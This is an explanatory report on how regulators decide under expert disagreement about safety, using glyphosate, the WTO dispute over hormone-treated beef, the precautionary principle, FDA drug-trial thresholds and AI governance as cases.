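# How to Regulate High-Stakes Technologies When Experts Disagree About Safety

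## Why expert disagreement about safety is hard to regulate

Governments regulate medicines, pesticides, aircraft, oil platforms, nuclear plants and, more recently, artificial intelligence because mistakes with these technologies can injure or kill large numbers of people, many of whom never accepted the risk. In most countries, an agency has the legal power to permit, restrict or forbid such a technology. The agency relies on experts, who often disagree. Two toxicologists with the same training may disagree about whether a set of animal studies points to a danger or reflects random variation, while a company that has applied for permission to sell its product waits for an answer.

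An agency cannot avoid the problem by delaying its decision. Delay leaves people exposed to any harm from a product already on sale, and it denies them any benefit from a product that is not yet on sale. *Fallacies of risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes ten errors of reasoning, including the "delay fallacy", which concludes that nobody should decide now because we will know more later. It also describes the "proof-seeking fallacy", which treats the absence of proof of danger as a reason to do nothing. Waiting can still be right, for example when a decisive trial will report in six months and the harm in the meantime is small, but the agency needs to justify waiting as it would any other choice.

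Policymakers face the same problem with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which drew on guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) builds on an earlier edition of that report and treats the experts' disagreements as a sign of fundamental uncertainty about where AI is heading. Some parties may also benefit from delay. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that calls for "evidence-based policy" helped to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. They still want policy to rest on evidence, and they propose that regulation should first aim to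 get that evidence produced.

### Four sources of disagreement

*Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) used a literature review and expert interviews to identify ten causes of disagreement, several of which would divide even honest and competent people. An older school of thought held that real experts agree, and so blamed disagreement on incompetence or bias. Regulators need to distinguish only four causes: different data, different models of how harm arises, different values about which error is worse, and different interests. These call for different remedies. For example, a new study may settle a dispute about data but will not help resolve one about values.

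The long dispute over glyphosate, for decades the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, involves all four. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first registered it in 1974. According to National Law Review's *Unpacking the Consequences of the Decision in Monsanto Company v. Durnell* (2026), every EPA review since 1991 has found it unlikely to cause cancer in people who follow the label, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union have reached similar conclusions.

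The EPA and IARC relied on different data when they reached opposite conclusions about glyphosate. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, counted the laboratory tests for genetic damage that each agency considered. Companies seeking registration had supplied 52 tests of pure glyphosate, of which one was positive. Another 52 had appeared in the public literature, of which 35 were positive. The EPA relied mostly on the company tests and IARC mostly on the published ones; the EPA's analysis included only 51 of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables. One reason, according to *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides*, is that regulators favour studies that follow the Good Laboratory Practice rules and give little weight to others, even sound ones. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, which defends the European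 assessment, instead criticises IARC's evidence on cancer in mice and rats, noting that EU assessors had the full industry reports while IARC worked from summaries.

Some of the conflict is also only apparent, because the two bodies addressed different questions. The EPA looked mainly at pure glyphosate and at what ordinary people eat, while IARC gave heavy weight to the mixtures that people actually spray and included workers with much higher exposure. A substance could be harmless in the amounts people eat and still harm workers who are exposed to much more of it.

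Experts can also disagree because they interpret the same data with different models. In assessing glyphosate, IARC and the EU assessors read the same studies of cancer in humans and saw the same mixture of positive and negative associations. IARC judged the positive associations biologically plausible, while the EU assessors judged them weak and implausible, because the two drew different conclusions from the animal and mechanistic studies about how, if at all, glyphosate could cause cancer. More data of the same kind may not resolve this disagreement. Manski, in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, makes a similar distinction between data and models. Poor data obscured how far the disease had spread, but predicting a policy's effects also required a model of transmission and of how people would behave.

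Experts' recommendations depend on their values as well as the facts. Suppose two toxicologists both put the chance that a pesticide causes cancer at one in ten, but one recommends a ban and the other approval. They agree on the science but disagree about whether it is worse to lose a useful product or to leave a carcinogen on the market. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, warns that expert opinion often contains values from outside the expert's field. A regulator who hears only the recommendation cannot tell how much of it is based on toxicology. Asking experts for the probability and the recommendation separately would help.

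Many of the experts also have a stake in the outcome, and an agency that excluded them all would have few people left to ask. Monsanto, which made Roundup, commissioned several of the reviews in this literature. Benbrook has served since 2016 as an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate, though he disclosed this and stated that the lawyers had no role in his paper. It is also hard to tell how much these interests affect the results. Only 1 of 52 company tests was positive, compared with 35 of 52 published tests, but an unknown part of that gap may arise because companies and academics largely ran different experiments. Benbrook's own figures show that bacterial mutation tests made up 51 of the 95 company tests on glyphosate and its mixtures, whereas 27 of the 29 tests for direct DNA damage from pure glyphosate came from the public literature.

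### Risk and ambiguity

In engineering, "risk" usually means the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. Decision theorists instead say that someone decides "under risk" when the probabilities are known. A situation is ambiguous when people can name the possible outcomes but do not agree on a single set of probabilities for them.

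Suppose an accident at a plant would kill 1,000 people. One team of engineers estimates the yearly probability of an accident at 1 in 100,000, and another estimates it at 1 in 1,000. The expected number of deaths per year is 0.01 on the first estimate and 1 on the second. If the law allows 0.1, the plant is acceptable on the first estimate and ten times over the limit on the second. The agency could average the two estimates, but neither team would believe the result, and the agency would have to decide how to average them.

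Pure risk, where the probabilities are known, hardly exists outside casinos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats known probabilities as a simplification that people choose to make, often a useful one. This simplification is reasonable for a valve with decades of failure records, but much less so for a new kind of component whose failure rate experts can only estimate. Theorists have developed several rules for deciding under ambiguity, where the probabilities are uncertain, but these rules can recommend opposite actions. Berger, Berger and colleagues (2021) argue in *Rational policymaking during a pandemic* that even informal use of decision theory makes a government's choices more transparent and responsible.

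### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator who must say yes or no can make two errors. False approval lets through something harmful, and false rejection keeps out something beneficial. To see how they are connected, imagine 200 products, half of them safe and half dangerous, and a laboratory test that gives each product a danger score. Dangerous products tend to score higher, but the test is noisy and the scores overlap. The regulator picks a cut-off and rejects everything above it. With the cut-off midway between the two groups, the results might look like this:

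| | 100 safe products | 100 dangerous products |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator approves | 84 correct approvals | 16 false approvals |
| Regulator rejects | 16 false rejections | 84 correct rejections |

These figures assume that the scores of safe and unsafe products each follow a bell curve, with averages two standard deviations apart. Suppose that 16 false approvals cause a scandal and the regulator lowers the cut-off to the average score of a safe product. False approvals fall to about 2, but false rejections rise to 50. A lenient regulator who instead raises the original cut-off by the same amount gets about 2 false rejections and 50 false approvals. With the same evidence, any change to the cut-off that reduces one kind of error increases the other.

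Better evidence can reduce false approvals without increasing false rejections. If the laboratory tests each product four times and averages the scores, the noise halves, and the original midway cut-off gives about 2 false approvals and 2 false rejections. This works only if the errors in the four tests are independent. The encyclopedia gives the example of three safety valves in one factory hall, which can all burn in the same fire, so multiplying their separate failure rates would understate the chance that all three fail. Tests can share a weakness in the same way, since a hundred more tests of pure glyphosate would provide little evidence about the mixture in the sprayer.

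MacGillivray objects to treating regulation as this kind of error control. He argues that risk regulators should measure the size of a risk, estimate the consequences of acting and of not acting, set out the uncertainty, and then decide by explicit values. This describes good practice fairly, and real agencies have options between yes and no, such as a lower dose or a warning label. But they must still decide whether the product can be sold, and because their knowledge is imperfect, they will sometimes allow unsafe products or block safe ones.

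### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses, whether it claims the technology is safe or dangerous. The standard of proof is how strong that side's evidence must be for it to win. Criminal courts require the prosecution to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while claimants in most civil suits need only show that their claim is more likely true than not. Together, the burden and standard determine the cut-off in the table. Requiring a company to prove safety to a high standard leads to few false approvals and many false rejections, while requiring the public to prove danger to a high standard has the opposite effect.

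In science, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that an effect exists, which keeps unfounded claims out of textbooks. This standard gives odd results when regulators adopt it unchanged. In the encyclopedia's example, the first studies of a chemical give grounds for suspicion but no proof. The suspicion never enters the textbooks, so an agency that acts only on textbook science never acts on it. By contrast, an airline that suspects an engine defect delays the flight without waiting for proof. Agencies can therefore accept weaker evidence for a protective measure than a journal would accept for a discovery, and the precautionary principle is a family of rules about when they should.

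AI companies and governments have tried both ways of assigning the burden of proof. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some schemes call for protective measures when new evidence of risk turns up, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. A lack of evidence therefore helps the developer under the first kind of scheme but counts against it under the second.

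### The main instruments

A ban forbids a product or practice, and anyone who wants it back has to persuade the government to lift the ban. Under approval regulation, a company may not sell a product until a government body has judged the required tests and granted permission. Certification is narrower. An authority finds that a design meets published safety requirements, which assumes someone already knows what to require. With a safety case, the operator instead writes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

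Disclosure with audit lets the company decide whether to go ahead but requires it to disclose how it handles safety and let an outsider check. Liability also lets the company go ahead, but makes it pay if a court later holds it responsible for harm. The risk of having to pay encourages care, but less so when the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

These instruments interfere with one another. John Durnell, a Missouri man who developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma after spraying Roundup for about twenty years, persuaded a jury that Monsanto should have warned him, and it awarded him $1.25 million. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two. Fritze and Owermohle (2026) report in *Supreme Court tosses $1.25 million verdict* that more than 100,000 people have sued over Roundup. The majority held that federal pesticide law bars Durnell's claim because a state-law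 duty to warn would add to the label that the EPA requires. Monsanto's lawyer had argued for one national standard instead of second-guessing by a single jury. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in the dissent that the ruling leaves Durnell "without a remedy" (KCUR, *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man*, 2026). The EPA's reading of the disputed science now counts for more. If that reading results in a false approval, juries can no longer correct it through failure-to-warn claims about the label.

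Agencies need a way to make such corrections because tests before sale miss some problems. Before carmakers introduced air bags widely around 1990, engineers tested them on dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The bags still caused a considerable number of injuries, mostly minor, and engineers reduced that number by studying real accidents. Many countries require this kind of monitoring for medicines.

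### Terms for the AI cases

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train such models. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, in which software feeds the model enormous amounts of data or sets it tasks, and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs better. Internal use begins when the developer's staff start using the model for work such as writing software, often before any customer has access. Public release gives outsiders access, either through a service the developer can switch off or as a downloadable file that nobody can recall. An independent evaluator is a person or body outside the developer's chain of command that tests the model or audits the developer's safety practices.

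The stages matter because the older regimes mostly check safety before sale or operation. An AI model with access to computer networks could do damage during training or internal use, before a rule that applies only at public release would take effect.

### What each case tests

Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef raises the question of how much science a government needs to justify a precautionary measure. From thalidomide to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, American drug regulators have had to weigh the risk of approving a bad drug against the risk of rejecting a good one, under public pressure from both sides. The regulator that certified the Boeing 737 MAX depended on the manufacturer for much of its knowledge. Britain extended safety cases to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, but the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 showed how these documents can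 become mere paperwork. In estimating earthquake risk at nuclear plants, an agency tried to combine many experts' probabilities into one. Experts on engineered flu viruses disagreed so widely about the odds of a disaster that the choice of decision rule became part of the dispute.

The AI cases begin with how much experts disagree, since a regulator should know whether they differ over catastrophic risk by a little or by orders of magnitude. OpenAI's safety cases for training, written after the attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, apply the offshore method to a hazard that can arise before anything is on sale. The government review of Anthropic's frontier model Claude Fable 5 is relevant to whether approval regulation could work for AI. Comparing audit laws with bills that would let governments block a model shows how the power to inspect differs from the power to stop.

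## Hormone-treated beef and the precautionary principle

Many cattle farmers in the United States and Canada give their animals hormones to make them grow faster. The dispute over this practice concerned six hormones: oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone, which cattle and people also produce naturally, and the synthetic trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA). Europe began to ban them in July 1981, after a scare about a synthetic oestrogen in Italian baby food. The 1981 directive still let member states allow five of the six for fattening until someone had examined their effects in detail. In December 1985 the Council of Ministers adopted a directive banning those five as well. The European Court of Justice annulled it on procedural grounds in February 1988, and within two weeks the Council adopted a replacement that was the same in substance. Nobody could now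 sell meat from hormone-fattened cattle in Europe, wherever the cattle came from.

The American and Canadian governments saw the European ban as a trade barrier with no scientific basis, and in 1995 the SPS (sanitary and phytosanitary) Agreement gave them a way to challenge it. This treaty governs food safety measures that affect trade between members of the World Trade Organization. Each country may choose its own level of protection and may exceed the standards of the Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards body, but Article 5.1 requires it to base its measures on a risk assessment. The expert committee that advises Codex had reviewed the hormones in 1988 and 1989, and the studies on record, which did not cover MGA, mostly concluded that they were safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice. A three-member panel heard both countries' complaints and in August 1997 found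 against the European Communities (now the EU), which appealed.

### The ruling of January 1998

The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law, agreed that the EU had broken the treaty but rejected much of the panel's reasoning. The panel had held that a country with a stricter rule than Codex must prove that the rule is justified. The Appellate Body ruled that countries have a right to stricter protection. The complaining countries must therefore first present enough evidence to win if the defending country doesn't respond, and the burden of proof passes to the defending country only after that.

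This changed little for the EU, because the Appellate Body found that the United States and Canada had presented such a case. Both countries had authorised the hormone MGA but declined to submit any assessment of it, saying the material was confidential. The panel received almost no evidence on MGA, yet the EU lost on that hormone too because it had no risk assessment to show.

The Appellate Body also required less of a risk assessment than the panel had. A government need not quantify the risk or show that it exceeds some minimum. It may consider what happens on real farms, including misuse of the hormones, but it may not rely on the purely theoretical doubt that remains because science can never prove anything absolutely safe.

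The Appellate Body held that a risk assessment need not adopt the majority scientific view. Governments usually follow mainstream opinion, but they may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", especially when the danger is life-threatening and imminent. Whether such an opinion reasonably supports the measure depends on the case.

The EU could cite a divergent opinion from George Lucier, one of the experts advising the panel. He estimated that of every million women then alive in the United States, Canada and Europe, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from cattle given oestrogen as prescribed. The Appellate Body observed that this could mean up to 371 people in an EU of 371 million, although that calculation includes men and Lucier's estimate covered only women. It objected that his figure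 did not come from research on hormone residues in meat, and that the studies that had examined those residues contradicted it. It did not dismiss the risk as too small. Reports by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) had a similar weakness, because they showed that hormones of these kinds can cause cancer but had not examined residues in meat.

The EU's argument about misuse failed for the same reason. The EU could have justified the ban by assessing how often farmers gave the wrong dose and what harm followed, but it submitted no such assessment.

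The EU had also argued that the precautionary principle was part of customary international law, so that scientists need not all agree about a risk before a government acts. The United States called precaution an "approach" and denied that it was law. The Appellate Body declined to decide whether it was law and held only that the principle could not override the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment. Article 5.7 of the treaty already allowed for precaution. Where the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, a government may adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, if it seeks better information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The EU had expressly not relied on this article, presumably because it wanted a permanent ban.

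### Retaliation and the ruling of 2008

The EU had until 13 May 1999 to comply with the WTO ruling against its ban on hormone-treated beef. It kept the ban and commissioned 17 studies. Arbitrators put the lost trade at 116.8 million US dollars a year for the United States and 11.3 million Canadian dollars for Canada. On 29 July 1999 the United States imposed duties of 100 per cent on a list of European goods, including Roquefort cheese, and French cheesemakers lost American customers as a result. Canada followed with its own duties three days later.

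A scientific committee of the EU reported on the hormones in 1999 and reviewed its opinion in 2000 and 2002 without changing it. In September 2003 the EU adopted a new directive that kept the ban on oestradiol-17β permanent, since the committee had concluded that the hormone could damage DNA and that nobody could identify a safe dose. The directive made the ban on the other five hormones provisional while the EU looked for better data. The EU said it now complied, but the United States and Canada disagreed and kept their duties, so this time the EU brought the complaint. A new panel found in March 2008 that neither part of the ban met the treaty's requirements.

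That panel had surveyed the views of six scientific experts and followed the majority, or whichever opinion was most detailed. In October 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that this was wrong because a panel should not decide which science is best. It should identify the scientific basis of the government's assessment and check that it comes from a respected and qualified source. The work must be rigorous enough to count as legitimate science in its field, but its conclusions can be a minority view. The panel should then check that the government reasoned objectively and coherently from that evidence, and that the result is strong enough to warrant the measure. An expert who disagrees with the government's conclusion can still help the panel make these checks.

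Vincent Cogliano, one of the six experts, told the panel that the EU assumed there was no safe dose of oestradiol, while the United States and Canada assumed there was one and that it was above the levels found in meat. He thought the evidence had demonstrated neither. The two sides were using different models of how harm arises, and a vote among six experts does not resolve that disagreement. Joseph Guttenplan, another of the six, thought the EU had done a thorough job of identifying possible harm, including to children before puberty, whose own oestrogen levels are very low, but he said the evidence that such harm occurs was weak. The panel quoted both men, but its ruling did not reflect their testimony.

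The Appellate Body also overturned the panel's finding on provisional measures. The panel had reasoned that because the evidence on the other five hormones had once been sufficient for international standards, only a critical mass of new findings could make it insufficient. The Appellate Body thought this too rigid and held that new evidence from a qualified source can justify a provisional measure if it casts real doubt on the earlier conclusions.

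Finding neutral experts had been difficult. International bodies and the parties suggested 71 people, of whom 40 were available and 35 sent in their details. At least one party objected to 34 of the 35. The panel chose two scientists, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, who had helped to write the international assessments that the EU was disputing. It argued that scientists revise their views all the time and that it needed people who knew those assessments well. The Appellate Body held that relying on them had denied the EU a fair process. Still, the panel faced a real difficulty, because few people understand the risks of a veterinary hormone in depth, and many of those who do have already taken part in a decision about it.

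The Appellate Body left the new ban and the duties in place without ruling that the ban was lawful, and told the parties to bring fresh proceedings on whether the EU had complied. According to WTO (2008), the EU declared itself satisfied with the overall conclusions, even though it still faced sanctions. The fresh proceedings never produced a ruling. In May 2009 the EU agreed to admit 20,000 tonnes a year of high-quality beef from untreated cattle duty-free, a quota that later rose to 45,000 tonnes, and the United States withdrew its duties in stages. The EU kept its ban, and neither side had to change its view of the science. Nobody had established whether the beef was safe. As Guttenplan had pointed out, there were basically no studies comparing similar populations who ate treated and untreated beef.

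### What the principle requires

The EU appealed to the precautionary principle, but the principle has no single definition. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than twenty and sorts them into weak, strong and super-strong. The standard weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations environment conference. The strong version comes from a 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at the Wingspread centre in Wisconsin. The European Commission published its own account of the principle in February 2000, about six months after the American duties began.

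| | What triggers action | What action follows | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage | Governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | No rule |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Threats of harm to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect | Precautionary measures, with no mention of their cost | The proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof |
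| Commission Communication (2000) | A scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot settle the level of risk | Anything from a research project to a ban, in proportion to the chosen level of protection and open to review | Each measure should indicate who must produce the missing evidence |

The Rio Declaration only stops governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. A government that follows it can still decide to do nothing, for instance because every available measure costs too much. The Wingspread Statement creates a duty to act. It would have reversed the result on MGA, because the companies that sold the hormone would have had to hand over their confidential studies or lose access to the market. Kaivanto's example of a super-strong version, by the environmentalist Brent Blackwelder, keeps an activity on hold until science shows that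 the damage "will not occur". This standard is stricter than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and no product could meet it.

The Commission's version is the closest to what a working regulator needs. It rules out aiming for zero risk and requires the regulator to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. OECD's *The precautionary principle* summarises critics' complaint that the Commission's version never specifies how much evidence is enough to trigger action. This was the central issue in the beef case, where the parties disagreed about whether an estimate like Lucier's was enough.

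### Does a strong version forbid everything?

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. Regulation creates risks too, so a rule that blocks any activity that might do harm until someone proves it safe also blocks a ban that might do harm. OECD's *The PP and innovation* illustrates this with a hypothetical regulator deciding whether to approve the first steam engine, but with modern scientific knowledge. Approval leads to global warming, while refusal leaves people in the scarcity that industry rescued them from, which also kills. Sunstein has little objection to weak versions like Rio's. He thinks the strong version seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks, often the vivid or man-made ones, and overlook the rest.

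Martin Peterson, a philosopher, raised a more formal problem in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He considered a rule that, between two options with equally terrible worst outcomes, always prefers the one less likely to end in disaster. Suppose one policy has a 1.0 in a million chance of disaster and otherwise changes nothing, while another has a 1.1 in a million chance and otherwise ends malaria. The rule picks the first policy, however large the benefits of the second. But most people accept that a big enough benefit can make up for a small enough increase in risk. Peterson proved that the rule cannot be combined with this idea and a few other ordinary requirements of rational choice, such as consistent rankings. Kaivanto similarly argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle treat some values as beyond any trade-off. Peterson still thinks precaution can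 guide belief, since it may be wise to presume that a suspect substance is toxic.

Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) answers these objections by limiting when the principle applies. He defends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only under conditions he adapts from John Rawls. The decision maker must have no reliable probabilities, must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and must face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. The outcomes must also be realistic possibilities rather than science fiction. Under these conditions, the principle does not lead to the paralysis Sunstein describes, since maximin always selects an option. Peterson's example no longer counts against the principle either, because it depends on known probabilities and on a gain as large as the end of malaria.

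The drawback of Gardiner's solution is that few cases qualify. European shoppers may have cared little about slightly cheaper beef, which would satisfy the condition about gains. But Lucier had offered a probability, and one additional cancer per million women, though terrible for the woman who gets it, is not obviously an outcome that a society must avoid no matter what. Gardiner's principle therefore gives the ban little support.

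Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), keeps the principle broader but requires precautions to be proportionate. This means, in part, that a version of the principle may not recommend a precaution that the same version would also forbid. The regulator decides how much evidence and how serious a harm are enough to justify action, then applies that standard to the precaution as well as to the product. Among the precautions that meet the standard, the regulator should prefer the less costly.

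Steel's consistency test would require the EU to judge its beef ban by the same evidential standard as the hormones, and its lawyers never showed that the ban passed. If one qualified estimate of harm is enough to ban the hormones, then one qualified estimate that a ban causes comparable harm, perhaps by driving farmers to black-market injections, is enough to rule out the ban. The 1997 panel touched on this when it noted that the EU had no evidence that misuse would be harder to control if hormones were legal under set conditions than if they were banned completely. The EU could have replied by setting a higher evidential standard, but then it would have needed more evidence against the hormones than Lucier's estimate. A regulator can also adjust the standard until its preferred option passes, so Steel's approach works best when the agency fixes the standard before it looks at the product.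 Sunstein's objection succeeds against the Wingspread statement read literally, but not against a principle with Gardiner's conditions or Steel's consistency test.

### Precaution and innovation in AI

In Europe, the argument over AI also involves an "innovation principle", which the European Risk Forum, a group representing industrial companies, proposed in 2013. It calls on officials to assess and address a policy's effect on innovation whenever they consider one. The OECD points out that the principle has no legal basis, unlike precaution, which has been in the EU treaties since Maastricht. Some critics see it as a lobbyists' device for neutralising precaution. In the United States, Castro and McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation wanted policymakers to replace precaution with the innovation principle in 2019, so that speculative fears could not hold back concrete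 benefits of AI.

Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because both require only that the regulator consider the harm from each kind of mistake. He shows this with a model like the earlier example of the 200 products. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best cut-off lies midway between the safe and the dangerous products. If approving a dangerous product is ten times as harmful as rejecting a safe one, his formula gives a lower cut-off, at which the regulator rejects 56 of the 100 safe products and approves only 2 of the dangerous ones.

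If the test is much worse, so that the averages of the two groups lie half a standard deviation apart instead of two, the best policy with the same ten-to-one costs is to reject practically everything, whatever the scores. If the costs are reversed, the best policy is to approve practically everything. Kaivanto identifies the blanket rejection with the weak precautionary principle and the blanket approval with the weak innovation principle. In both cases the evidence is too poor to change the decision, so there is no benefit in waiting for the next test result.

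When the potential losses are more evenly balanced, Kaivanto recommends that the regulator wait and monitor. Regulatory sandboxes, which the EU's AI Act provides for, do this by letting companies test a product under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale, which keeps the harm from any mistake manageable. He thinks they can work for particular applications of general-purpose AI models, but not for the models themselves.

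The model clarifies what people disagree about, but using it requires a regulator to estimate the probability that a system is dangerous and the harm from wrongly approving it. Experts dispute both for the most capable AI systems. Gardiner's principle does not require probabilities, but it applies only if society cares little about the gains it would give up, and many supporters of AI expect those gains to be enormous. Someone who expects AI mainly to make office work cheaper might agree that this condition is met, but someone who expects it to cure most cancers will not.

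Bronwyn Howell argues against precaution for generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. She argues that current AI rules grew out of precautionary risk management for older "big data" systems, and that this approach does not suit generative models, which come from a different computing paradigm. She would regulate specific applications case by case instead of imposing general rules on the technology.

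Under her proposal, a regulator could test a medical chatbot against patients' needs, which is much easier than testing a general model against every possible use. But if nobody can foresee what a general model will do, that is a reason for caution as well as for doubting general rules. Rules for applications would also miss any harm during training or internal use.

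## Drug approval from thalidomide to aducanumab

The beef dispute depended heavily on who had to produce the evidence. American drug law has clearly put that burden on the company since 1962, barring it from selling a new medicine until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and works.

Before then, under a 1938 law, a company had only to file an application with evidence of safety, and it could start selling the drug unless the FDA rejected the application within a fixed period, normally 60 days. Seidman adds in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that companies could meanwhile give the drug to doctors for "investigational" use with practically no supervision.

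A German company sold thalidomide as a sedative from 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. About 10,000 babies worldwide were born with missing limbs or other injuries. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, blocked the drug's approval because she thought it had not been tested enough. But doctors there had already received over 2.5 million experimental tablets and given them to about 20,000 patients, 624 of them reported as pregnant. Seidman counts ten babies born with deformities to women who took these tablets in early pregnancy. The doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

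Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now needed the FDA's permission before testing a drug in people, and they had to use "adequate and well-controlled investigations" to show that it worked. Under the old law, a drug could be sold if the FDA did not reach a decision within a time limit. Congress removed that limit, so a drug now stayed off the market while the agency was undecided.

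The requirement to prove that a drug is effective came out of hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver began in 1959 on expensive new drugs of doubtful value. It had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative and which the old law had kept off the American market. But Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have passed the requirement without the thalidomide scandal.

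### The route to approval

A company first studies a compound in the laboratory and in animals to see whether it does anything useful and whether it is poisonous. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing in people. The trials may start after 30 days unless the agency objects, and the volunteers must give informed consent.

Human testing normally has three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy, take the drug so researchers can learn what doses the body tolerates. In phase 2, researchers test it in up to a few hundred patients to look for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit. In phase 3, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an existing treatment. Most compounds fail at some point in this process. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, cite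 an estimate from the 1970s that fewer than one in ten compounds entering human trials became products.

The company then submits a new drug application with all its data. FDA doctors, statisticians and other scientists review it, usually in ten months to a year, but faster if the drug promises a large improvement. In difficult cases the agency may consult an advisory committee of outside experts. The committee hears from the company, FDA staff and the public in an open meeting, then takes a nonbinding vote on questions the agency has written. When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves the label, which lists the drug's uses, doses and known risks and limits what the company may claim in advertising.

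Since 1992, the FDA has had a shortcut called accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can rely on a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, if the FDA thinks it reasonably likely to predict a real benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

Monitoring continues after a drug goes on sale because trials miss rare side effects. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 people on the drug has about a one in four chance of including at least one case. Companies must report the injuries they learn of, and the FDA can order new studies, add warnings to the label or withdraw its approval. When a drug has to come off the market, the company usually withdraws it before the agency forces it to.

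### How the trial threshold sets the error rate

A useless drug can pass a trial by luck, if the patients who happened to receive it were going to do better anyway. The significance level is the probability that a useless drug passes this way. The power is the probability that an effective drug passes, and a company can raise it by recruiting more patients. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) gives the usual values as 2.5 per cent for significance and 80 per cent for power.

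Suppose that companies bring 1,000 drugs to their final trials and that 200 of them work. The table shows what happens if the FDA requires one successful trial and if it requires two.

| | 200 effective drugs | 800 useless drugs | Useless share of approved drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial | 160 approved, 40 rejected | 20 approved, 780 rejected | 11% |
| Two trials, both successful | 128 approved, 72 rejected | 0.5 approved, 799.5 rejected | 0.4% |

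The second trial almost eliminates false approvals, but patients lose another 32 effective drugs unless companies pay for larger trials.

The significance level sets the share of useless drugs that are approved, but the share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many of the candidates work. If only 50 of the 1,000 drugs work, a single trial of each leads to 40 correct approvals and about 24 false ones, so more than a third of the approved drugs are useless.

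### A different threshold for each disease

An FDA lawyer told Seidman in the 1970s that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. In 2006 the agency approved it for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy. The FDA thus accepts more danger from a drug when the disease is worse. But the conventional 2.5 per cent limit on the chance of an ineffective drug passing its trial is the same for every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that this convention came from manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does far less harm.

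Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the threshold should be for 25 of the most lethal diseases in the United States. The 2015 working paper explains the method. To estimate how much a patient loses when the FDA rejects an effective drug, they gave each disease a severity score between 0 and 1. They added a year's deaths from the disease to the years people lived with disability because of it, weighted by the severity of the disability, then divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They applied the same formula to the side effects of medical treatment in general and got 0.07, which they used as the harm per patient from approving a useless drug.

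They also counted harm during the trial itself, because some volunteers take a useless drug and because a larger trial delays an effective one for everybody. Finally, they assumed that half of all candidate drugs work, and searched for the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm. The working paper's results include these:

| Disease | Severity | Best significance level |
|---|---|---|
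| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
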